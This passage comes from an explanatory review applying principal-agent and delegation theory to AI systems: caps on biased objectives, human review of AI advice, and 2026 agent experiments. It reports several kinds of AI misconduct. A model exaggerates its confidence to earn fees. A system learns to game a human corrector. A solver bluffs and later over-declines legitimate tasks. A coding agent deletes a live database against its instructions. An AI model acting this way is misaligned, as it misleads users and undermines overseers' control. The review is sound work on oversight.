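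This is useful for dealing with a provider, which receives the money and pays for the computing, but much weaker as an account of the model. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen accept that their assumption partly conflates the provider with the model, and reply that a model may pick up its provider's goals through training. The calculation also treats each model's chance of giving a long answer as fixed. A provider that could control length would have a good reason to keep answers short, so the contract might create the kind of distortion that Baker described.

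*Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent with mistaken beliefs about its surroundings. Suppose a task costs the agent 1, and the agent thinks it has a 50% chance of success when the true chance is 20%. A promise of 2 for success is enough to make the agent try, but the principal pays only 0.4 on average. In simulations with five states and three actions, the principal promised more to a mistaken agent but paid less and was better off.

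The principal can infer the agent's beliefs from its actions. This worked in simulations when the list of possible beliefs included the true one and the agent made several decisions per round, but Yılmaz and colleagues have no general proof yet. The useful finding for designers is that the same reward can produce different behaviour in two systems that expect different consequences. It is harder to recommend paying a mistaken worker less than the task costs.

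In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoid the question of what a model wants by using "incentive" to mean only a training signal that makes some behaviour more likely. They borrow their theory from the economics of crime and train two models together: a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check the answers.

Suppose the solver gains 1 from bluffing, and a caught bluff earns it 4 less than an answer that passes. Bluffing lowers the solver's expected payoff once the auditor checks more than 1/4 of answers. The auditor gains 3 for catching a bluff, loses 1 for a false alarm, and loses another 1 for every check, so checking lowers its expected payoff once more than (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or half, of the answers are honest. Neither can gain by changing its behaviour when the auditor checks a quarter of the answers and half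 are honest.

Doubling the penalty for a caught bluff halves how often the auditor checks, to one answer in eight, but doesn't make the solver more honest at this equilibrium. Increasing the auditor's reward for a catch from 3 to 9 raises the share of honest answers to 80%. However, nothing in the model moves the solver and auditor towards this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting the rewards during training.

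In the experiment, the solver wrote code or declined to answer, and the auditor tried to write a test that the code would fail. After each of 80 rounds, a program measured the results against a table of the designers' values and chose one of eight sets of rewards for the next round. Wrong answers fell from 62% to 29% of all attempts and refusals. They stayed at about 60% under two fixed sets of rewards and when the solver trained alone.

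That is a large difference, but it comes from a single training run of each kind with a small model. It is also unclear how much the economics contributed, since the method resembles the reward search that Singh and his colleagues described in 2009. Training with each of the eight sets held fixed would help show whether the changing rewards mattered or whether one of the eight was better than the two fixed ones.

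On 400 new programming tasks, the solver trained with changing rewards gave wrong answers 57% of the time, compared with 84% for a solver trained with a fixed right-or-wrong reward. But it declined so often that it scored below the original, untrained model on the designers' own values, which were 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an error the auditor caught, 0.1 for declining and −1 for an error the auditor missed. With these values, the solver should answer only when it has more than a 55% chance of being right if the auditor misses every error, but more than 28% is enough if the auditor catches half. A solver that learned when to decline on one set of tasks, with one auditor, can therefore be far too cautious on another. Agarwal and colleagues suggest adjusting the values for the new tasks, so someone has to decide again how much better it is to decline than to be wrong.

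## Deciding how much authority to hand over

A company with an imperfect objective can still choose how much authority to give the system that uses it. It can let the system act freely, let it act within limits, or have it advise a person who makes the decision. The earlier split between frequent, rare and in-between states suggests which cases to send to a person, but it assumes that the system does what the company wants in the other cases. If the objective has gaps, as contracts do, the company also needs to decide how far to trust the system.

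### The right to give orders

Employers face a similar choice about their staff. *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) compares a sales contract, in which the parties agree on a specific task, with an employment contract, in which the worker accepts a wage and lets the employer choose the task later, within limits.

Suppose a shop needs help on Saturday with either serving or stocktaking. Each is equally likely, and the shop won't know which until that morning. The job it turns out to need is worth 100 and the other is worth 40. A worker will do either for 50. If the shop buys a day of serving in advance, it gains 20 on average. If it hires the worker and tells them on Saturday which job to do, it gains 50.

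The worker won't accept every possible order. On one Saturday in five there is ice on the roof. Clearing it would be worth 120 to the shop, but the worker would want 300 to do it. Once the wage is fixed, the shop would give the order anyway. A worker who expected this would ask for an extra 50 a day to allow it (a fifth of 250), and the shop would gain only 4 (a fifth of 20), so both do better with a contract that excludes roof work. Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt describe Simon's trade-off as one between flexibility and the risk that the employer misuses its authority.

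A designer who fixes an objective in advance gives up some of that flexibility, because the system will keep pursuing the objective after circumstances change. Keeping the right to step in preserves the flexibility. But the people running the shop learn on Saturday what needs doing, whereas an automated system often receives the facts before anyone else does. Limits on the system also protect its owner, rather than the worker as in the shop.

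### A limit in place of a better objective

Bengt Holmström analysed this version of the problem in 1984. A principal lets a better-informed agent choose, but only from a set of permitted actions, called the delegation set.

Suppose a bank uses an automated system to set credit limits for new customers. The right limit for a customer is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $10,000, and the system can determine it exactly. But the system's objective counts interest and omits part of the cost of bad debts, so the limit that maximizes its objective is $2,000 too high. In units of $10,000, the right limit is the state θ, uniform on 0 to 1. The bank's ideal action is θ, while the system's objective is highest at θ + 0.2. The bank's loss is the squared difference between the action and θ.

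If the bank ignores the system, it should give everyone 0.5, for an expected loss of 1/12, or 0.083. If the system chooses freely, every limit is 0.2 too high and the loss is 0.040. Now suppose the bank caps limits at 0.8. The system still chooses θ + 0.2 for customers with θ below 0.6, and gives everyone else 0.8. The loss is

0.6 × 0.2² + ∫ from 0.6 to 1 of (0.8 − θ)² dθ = 0.024 + 0.005 = 0.029

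The cap makes no customer's limit less accurate. At θ = 0.8 the limit is now exactly right, and at θ = 1 it is 0.2 too low instead of 0.2 too high. For any bias b up to 0.5, the best cap is 1 − b and the loss is b² − 4b³/3.

Without a cap, the bank would have to reduce the objective's bias from 0.2 to about 0.17 to achieve a loss of 0.029. A limit on actions can therefore partly substitute for a better objective. The limit matters more when the objective is worse. With a bias of 0.4, an uncapped system has a loss of 0.16, nearly twice the loss from ignoring it. A cap at 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.075, so the system is still worth using.

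A bank that doesn't know whether its system aims too high or too low can add a floor at 0.2. A system that aims 0.2 too high never chooses less than 0.2, so the floor doesn't affect it, and a system that aims 0.2 too low never reaches the cap. The bank gets 0.029 in either case. If the system has no bias, the two limits reduce the bank's payoff by about 0.005.

### Deciding on the system's advice

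Having an employee set each limit after reading the system's recommendation may be safer, depending on how the system responds to the employee.

If the system always recommends the limit it ranks highest, and the bank knows that this is 0.2 too high, the employee can subtract 0.2 and get every limit right. Many prediction models are like this, because their output doesn't depend on how people use it.

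But a system trained on the limits that customers finally receive could learn to add 0.4 once the employee starts subtracting 0.2. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) worked out what an adviser can convey when each side anticipates the other. With a bias of 0.2, the system can credibly report only whether θ is below or above 0.1, and the employee then sets the limit at 0.05 or 0.55. At θ = 0.1 the system wants 0.3, which is equally far from both limits. It prefers the lower limit when θ is below 0.1 and the higher one when θ is above 0.1, so it has no reason to misreport. It would gain by exaggerating if it reported on a more detailed scale.

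| Arrangement | Expected squared error | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank ignores the system | 0.083 | $2,890 |
| Employee decides, and the system anticipates this | 0.061 | $2,470 |
| System decides freely | 0.040 | $2,000 |
| System decides, with a cap at $8,000 | 0.029 | $1,710 |
| Employee corrects a system that doesn't anticipate this | 0 | $0 |

(The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error.)

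Having a person decide with a machine's advice is thus either the best arrangement in the table or nearly the worst, depending on the row. A bank would want to know which row applies to it before paying employees to review the machine's recommendations.

### Formal and real authority

The employee in the table reads every recommendation carefully, which real employees often don't. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A manager with no time to study a proposal will probably approve it, so the subordinate who wrote it has the real authority. This can help the manager, because subordinates who expect to get their way have more reason to research their proposals.

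Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a person or an AI should decide when the person's effort depends on who has authority. The AI's choice may be closer to what the principal wants, but the principal also needs the person to work to learn what each option is worth.

Suppose an insurer gains 10 from the best settlement of a claim and 8 from the one a claims handler would choose after investigating. An uninformed settlement is worth 0. The handler's investigation succeeds 90% of the time if the findings will always be used, and proportionally less often if they will be used in only some cases. An AI finds the best settlement for 60% of claims.

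- If the handler has authority and the AI covers for failed investigations, the average is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 10 = 7.80.
- If the AI has authority, the handler's findings count in only 40% of cases, so investigations succeed only 36% of the time. The average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.36 × 8 = 7.15.

The insurer should leave the handler in charge, even though each of the AI's settlements is better than the handler's. With these numbers, the AI should have authority only if it finds the best settlement more than 75% of the time. Under AI authority, raising the AI's success rate from 0 to 30% lowers the average from 7.20 to 6.53, because the handler puts in less effort.

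Athey and colleagues reach similar conclusions in their model. A principal who wants the person's effort is more likely to give that person authority, invests less in making the AI reliable, and may adopt a biased AI. Presumably, people work harder to find an answer if they dislike the one they would otherwise get. A biased AI seems a risky way to motivate staff, especially if the bias harms customers. The insurer could instead check the quality of investigations and reward good ones.

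The problem is most serious where people still have to handle the unusual cases. In an article for Stanford's business school, Miller (2020) notes that AI systems are much better than people at seeing all around a car but often worse at dealing with erratic drivers. He also warns that giving machines too much authority can reduce people's motivation.

### What reviewers should look for

A company can also give people authority over only part of a decision. Agrawal and colleagues show in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that which part people should decide depends on how good the machine's predictions are.

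In the earlier example from that paper, spotting a hidden opportunity was worth 0.1 per case without a prediction, and spotting a hidden cost was worth 0.2 with a perfect one. If the machine identifies the state with probability e, the two abilities are worth 0.1(1 − e) and 0.2e. They are equal when e is one third. Above that, people's ability to stop a risky action is more useful than their ability to start one. A bank with a very good fraud model would lose little by letting the model release payments and giving its analysts only a veto.

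A veto is useful only if someone has time to use it. In the same paper, a person covering several kinds of case gets worse at spotting hidden costs as the number of kinds grows. Suppose an analyst could review up to four kinds of payment, whose hidden problems cost $10,000, $6,000, $3,000 and $1,000 a day.

| Kinds of payment reviewed | Share of problems found | Value of problems found per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
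| 1 | 95% | $9,500 |
| 2 | 80% | $12,800 |
| 3 | 60% | $11,400 |
| 4 | 40% | $8,000 |

The analyst should review only the first two kinds. At the current success rate of 80%, the analyst would find $2,400 worth of problems a day in the third kind, but reviewing it too would lower the success rate and lose $3,200 on the first two. The machine therefore has real authority over the last two kinds, even though the analyst has the right to overrule it and would often improve the decision.

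If the most costly problems become more common, the machine may be given authority over more kinds of payment. If the first kind's problems were worth $40,000 a day, the analyst should review only that kind, which would find $38,000 of problems instead of $36,800. The analyst's judgement would then be more valuable but cover less of the bank's business. Agrawal and colleagues prove the general result for an increase in the share of cases where judgement matters most.

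This is a sensible use of scarce attention as long as the bank knows about it. But managers may see a human veto on the organisation chart and assume that someone is checking everything. In the American health programme, doctors' reviews corrected little of the algorithm's bias.

### When the AI may be friend or foe

So far the principal has known roughly how the agent's aims differ from its own. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a hospital that doesn't know whether its AI is aligned. The hospital can control the AI only by choosing which facts about patients to show it.

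The hospital knows from past records what share of patients needs a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The hospital picks an extra attribute to reveal, such as a pattern in the patient's heartbeat, without knowing how it relates to the need for treatment. The AI then reports how need varies with the attribute, and the hospital treats everyone whose reported chance of needing treatment is at least 50%. An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned one gives the most harmful report consistent with the hospital's records.

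Suppose 30% of all patients need treatment and 10% have the attribute. At best, everyone with the attribute needs treatment and the AI says so, for an average payoff of 0.1 per patient. At worst, none of them need it and the AI reports that they all do, for an average payoff of −0.1. Even a hostile AI cannot get the other 90% treated, because at most a third of them can need treatment and the hospital would notice if the AI reported a higher share. The hospital can therefore limit the damage to 10% of patients by revealing only a rare attribute.

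That protection weakens when need is closer to 50%. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the attribute divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. The AI could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. This fits the records, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%. The hospital would then treat the whole larger group. If in fact everyone in the smaller group needs treatment, the hospital would treat 60% of its patients unnecessarily and nobody who needed it.

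| What the attribute singles out, when 40% need treatment | Best case | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (the AI has no influence) | 0 | 0 |
| Just under 20% of patients | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The best choice depends on α, the weight the hospital puts on the worst case, which it might set to the chance that the AI is misaligned. The hospital should reveal the 40% attribute if α is below 1/3, the 20% attribute if α is between 1/3 and 1/2, and nothing if α is above 1/2. For groups in which fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment, the middle option is never best. The hospital should then reveal enough for an aligned AI to sort patients perfectly if α is below 1/2, and nothing if it is above.

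These cut-offs depend on the payoffs. If a needless treatment did four times as much harm as a needed treatment did good, the hospital where 30% of patients need treatment should shut out the AI whenever α was above 1/5.

Fudenberg and Liang also let the hospital limit how strongly the attribute can predict need. If no more than a third of patients need treatment and α is in a middle range, the best attributes identify patients who definitely need it and group everyone else together. The AI's evidence can then show conclusively that a patient should be treated, but it can never rule treatment out.

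The worst case is very pessimistic because it combines an AI that knows the truth, and whose goal is the exact opposite of the hospital's, with an attribute that makes the AI's false report as harmful as possible. The lending system that aims $2,000 too high is nothing like this. The model also leaves out what the hospital would learn from its first patients, whose results could quickly expose a false report. But it assumes that the hospital's records are right and that the hospital can find an attribute of any rarity, which favors the hospital. Restricting what an AI knows can limit how many people it affects, even if nobody can check its advice, and this seems to be the lesson most likely to hold in practice.

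### Better informed but imperfectly aligned

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider agents whose aims are only partly wrong. They weigh an agent's alignment against its accuracy and its "reach", the problems and options it has access to.

In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed for 0. On her own, she should open it, for an average of 2. She could instead let Bob decide after he learns one value that is not in the box. If he shared her aims, he would leave the box closed whenever he learned that it didn't contain 8, and Alice's average would rise to 2.33.

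But Bob values the contents at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. If he values them at 4 more, he opens every box whatever he knows about it, and Alice gets 2. If he values them at 3 less, he opens the box only after ruling out −5, and she gets 1.83. Her overall average is 1.92, less than the 2 she would get by deciding for herself, so she should do that. Bob's information would raise her average by 0.33 if he were aligned, but his misalignment lowers it by 0.42. If there were more than a 20% chance that he shared her aims exactly, she should let him decide.

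An agent's wider reach can outweigh misalignment too. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but Alice may face any of three boxes and Bob any of five, including two that are always worth opening. Alice averages 0.67 per decision and Bob 1.90, so she would gain from delegating even if he kept 1.20 each time. Wider reach can also be a reason not to delegate, because some of the extra options may be terrible.

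These calculations apply to one kind of decision at a time. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal willing to hand over every kind of decision needs a near-perfectly aligned agent. After learning the agent's beliefs and aims, the principal would have to agree with its ranking of any two actions. So an agent's success at booking travel gives a company little reason to let it manage its pension fund as well.

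The proof assumes that both sides consistently maximise expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this is rarely true, particularly of neural networks, but argue that inconsistent or opaque systems would only make delegation harder to justify.

### Do agents follow the objective their user states?

All of these models take the agent's aims as given. Experiments published in 2026 test whether AI agents pursue the aims people assign them.

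In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested personal agents that can read a user's profile and email. They created 32 synthetic users who differed in wealth, employment, health, life events and neighbourhood, and had 13 models recommend flights, health insurance and graduate programmes from fixed lists of 200 options. Rich and poor users made identical requests across the 325,000 experiments.

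When users expressed no view on price, eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The gap for flights was $198 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $92 with GPT-5.5. This might be good service, since wealthy travellers may well prefer a comfortable seat, but a gap is harder to defend when the user asks for the cheapest flight. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap shrank to about $20.

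A numerical price limit nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, although Gemini 2.5 Flash was again an exception. Like the cap on credit limits, it worked without changing the system's objective. The limit was set at the 25th percentile of prices, so any agent that obeyed it had little room to treat users differently. The small gap is therefore good evidence that most agents obey a numerical limit, but much weaker evidence that they have adopted the user's aim.

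Flight gaps ranged from $92 to $198, and blocking the financial part of the profile reduced them to no more than $17. But blocking employment raised Claude Opus 4.8's gap for monthly insurance from $284 to $317, apparently because the model relied more on the financial details that remained. Real users would have messier inboxes and could argue with the recommendations, so the gaps may differ in ordinary use.

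Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) gave agents a more exact objective in *Welfare-Opaque Income*. In 4,500 runs, five AI models chose a worker's weekly hours from a list that showed income, unmet need, fatigue and a score for each option. When told to act faithfully for the worker, the models always chose the option with the highest score. When the instructions included a conflicting objective, Claude mostly still chose that option, GLM mostly chose fewer hours, GPT-mini mostly chose more, and Qwen moved in both directions.

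The models agreed much less with the intended ranking when they had a formula instead of the finished scores, and hardly at all when they had only the underlying facts. An agent can therefore fail a user by miscalculating an objective it is trying to follow. If a formula exists, engineers can calculate the score in ordinary code and give the agent the result.

An agent may also faithfully pursue somebody else's objective. In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), a user decides whether to delegate a task after the AI reports its confidence, and the AI earns a fee whenever the user delegates. The researchers told a language model its true chance of success on each task and let it choose what to report. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

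They then used real maths questions, for which the model had to estimate its own chances of being right. When it reported at least 90% confidence, its answers were right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% of the time inside it.

Arghal and colleagues calculate that, with the exaggeration in the first experiment, a trusting user would lose 68% of the value an honest agent would have provided. A user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated would still lose about 48%, because many of the reports would no longer let the user tell easy tasks from hard ones. The users were simulated and the researchers built the fee into the experiment, so the result doesn't show how often commercial systems exaggerate, but it gives a bank reason to be careful with advice from a system whose maker earns more when the bank accepts it.

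### Questions before signing off

Someone who approves an automated system should be able to answer these questions about it:

- **What does the objective leave out, and which way does that push the system?** The answer determines where to put the limits. If nobody knows the direction, the system needs limits on both sides.
- **Which limits would hold if the system ignored its instructions?** In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, as Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* Without permission to delete the database, the agent could not have done so.
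- **How much harm could permitted actions add up to before anyone noticed?** A lending system that sets 500 limits a day, each $2,000 too high, offers $1 million of excess credit daily without breaking any rule about single customers. It may need a limit on the total.
- **What could the system do without knowing?** An agent that books flights rarely needs to read bank statements.
- **Who will really decide?** A reviewer with 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The approver should know how many recommendations reviewers change, and whether the changes are improvements.
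- **Does the system do better than the people it would replace, at this particular task?** For small, repeated decisions, a company can alternate between the two and compare results. Herrmann and colleagues suggest this, but warn that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.
- **Which changes would need a new approval?** A new tool can extend an agent's reach even if its objective stays the same.
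- **When would a person take over, and when would the system get control back?** Yan and colleagues found that a record of earlier errors helped predict later ones, both in coding sessions and in a benchmark of multi-step tasks, so one error is a reason to check the next few steps more closely. They also trained a policy for switching control between a person and an AI, but tested it only in simulations, where the costs of errors, checking and handovers were known. A company would have to estimate those costs for itself.
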